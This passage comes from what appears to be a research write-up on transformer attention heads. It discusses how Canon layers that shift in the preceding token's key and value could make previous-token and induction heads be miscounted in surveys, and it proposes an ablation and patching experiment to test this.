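The random starting weights would put about 32 sets in each cell. After training, only 17 sets combined the preceding token's key with the current token's value, as suits an induction head. Most took the key and value mainly from the same token. These counts are based only on the relative size of the weights, so they miss some behaviour. For example, one set in layer 17 relies mainly on the preceding key but subtracts part of the preceding value.

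The 52 sets in the last cell show why an ordinary survey could be misleading. If a position holds only the preceding token's key and value, a head that attends to its own position reads the token before it. It works as a previous-token head, but a survey would label it self-attending. Similarly, a duplicate-token head would appear to attend to the token after the earlier copy, and a survey would count it as an induction head.

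Canon layers could even make previous-token attention easier to learn. After a Canon layer, the vector at position i contains information about token i − 1. A head could use that information in its query to find the matching token at position i − 1, along with any earlier copies. The number of previous-token heads could therefore rise or fall, and the performance gains do not show which.

A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the shift, keeping everything else, including RoPE, the same. Patching could then show which heads carry information from the preceding token, regardless of their attention patterns. If removing these heads did less harm than in the standard model, the shift would be doing part of what they do there. If removing them did as much harm, the gains would have to come from something else, such as mixing inside the MLPs or easier training.
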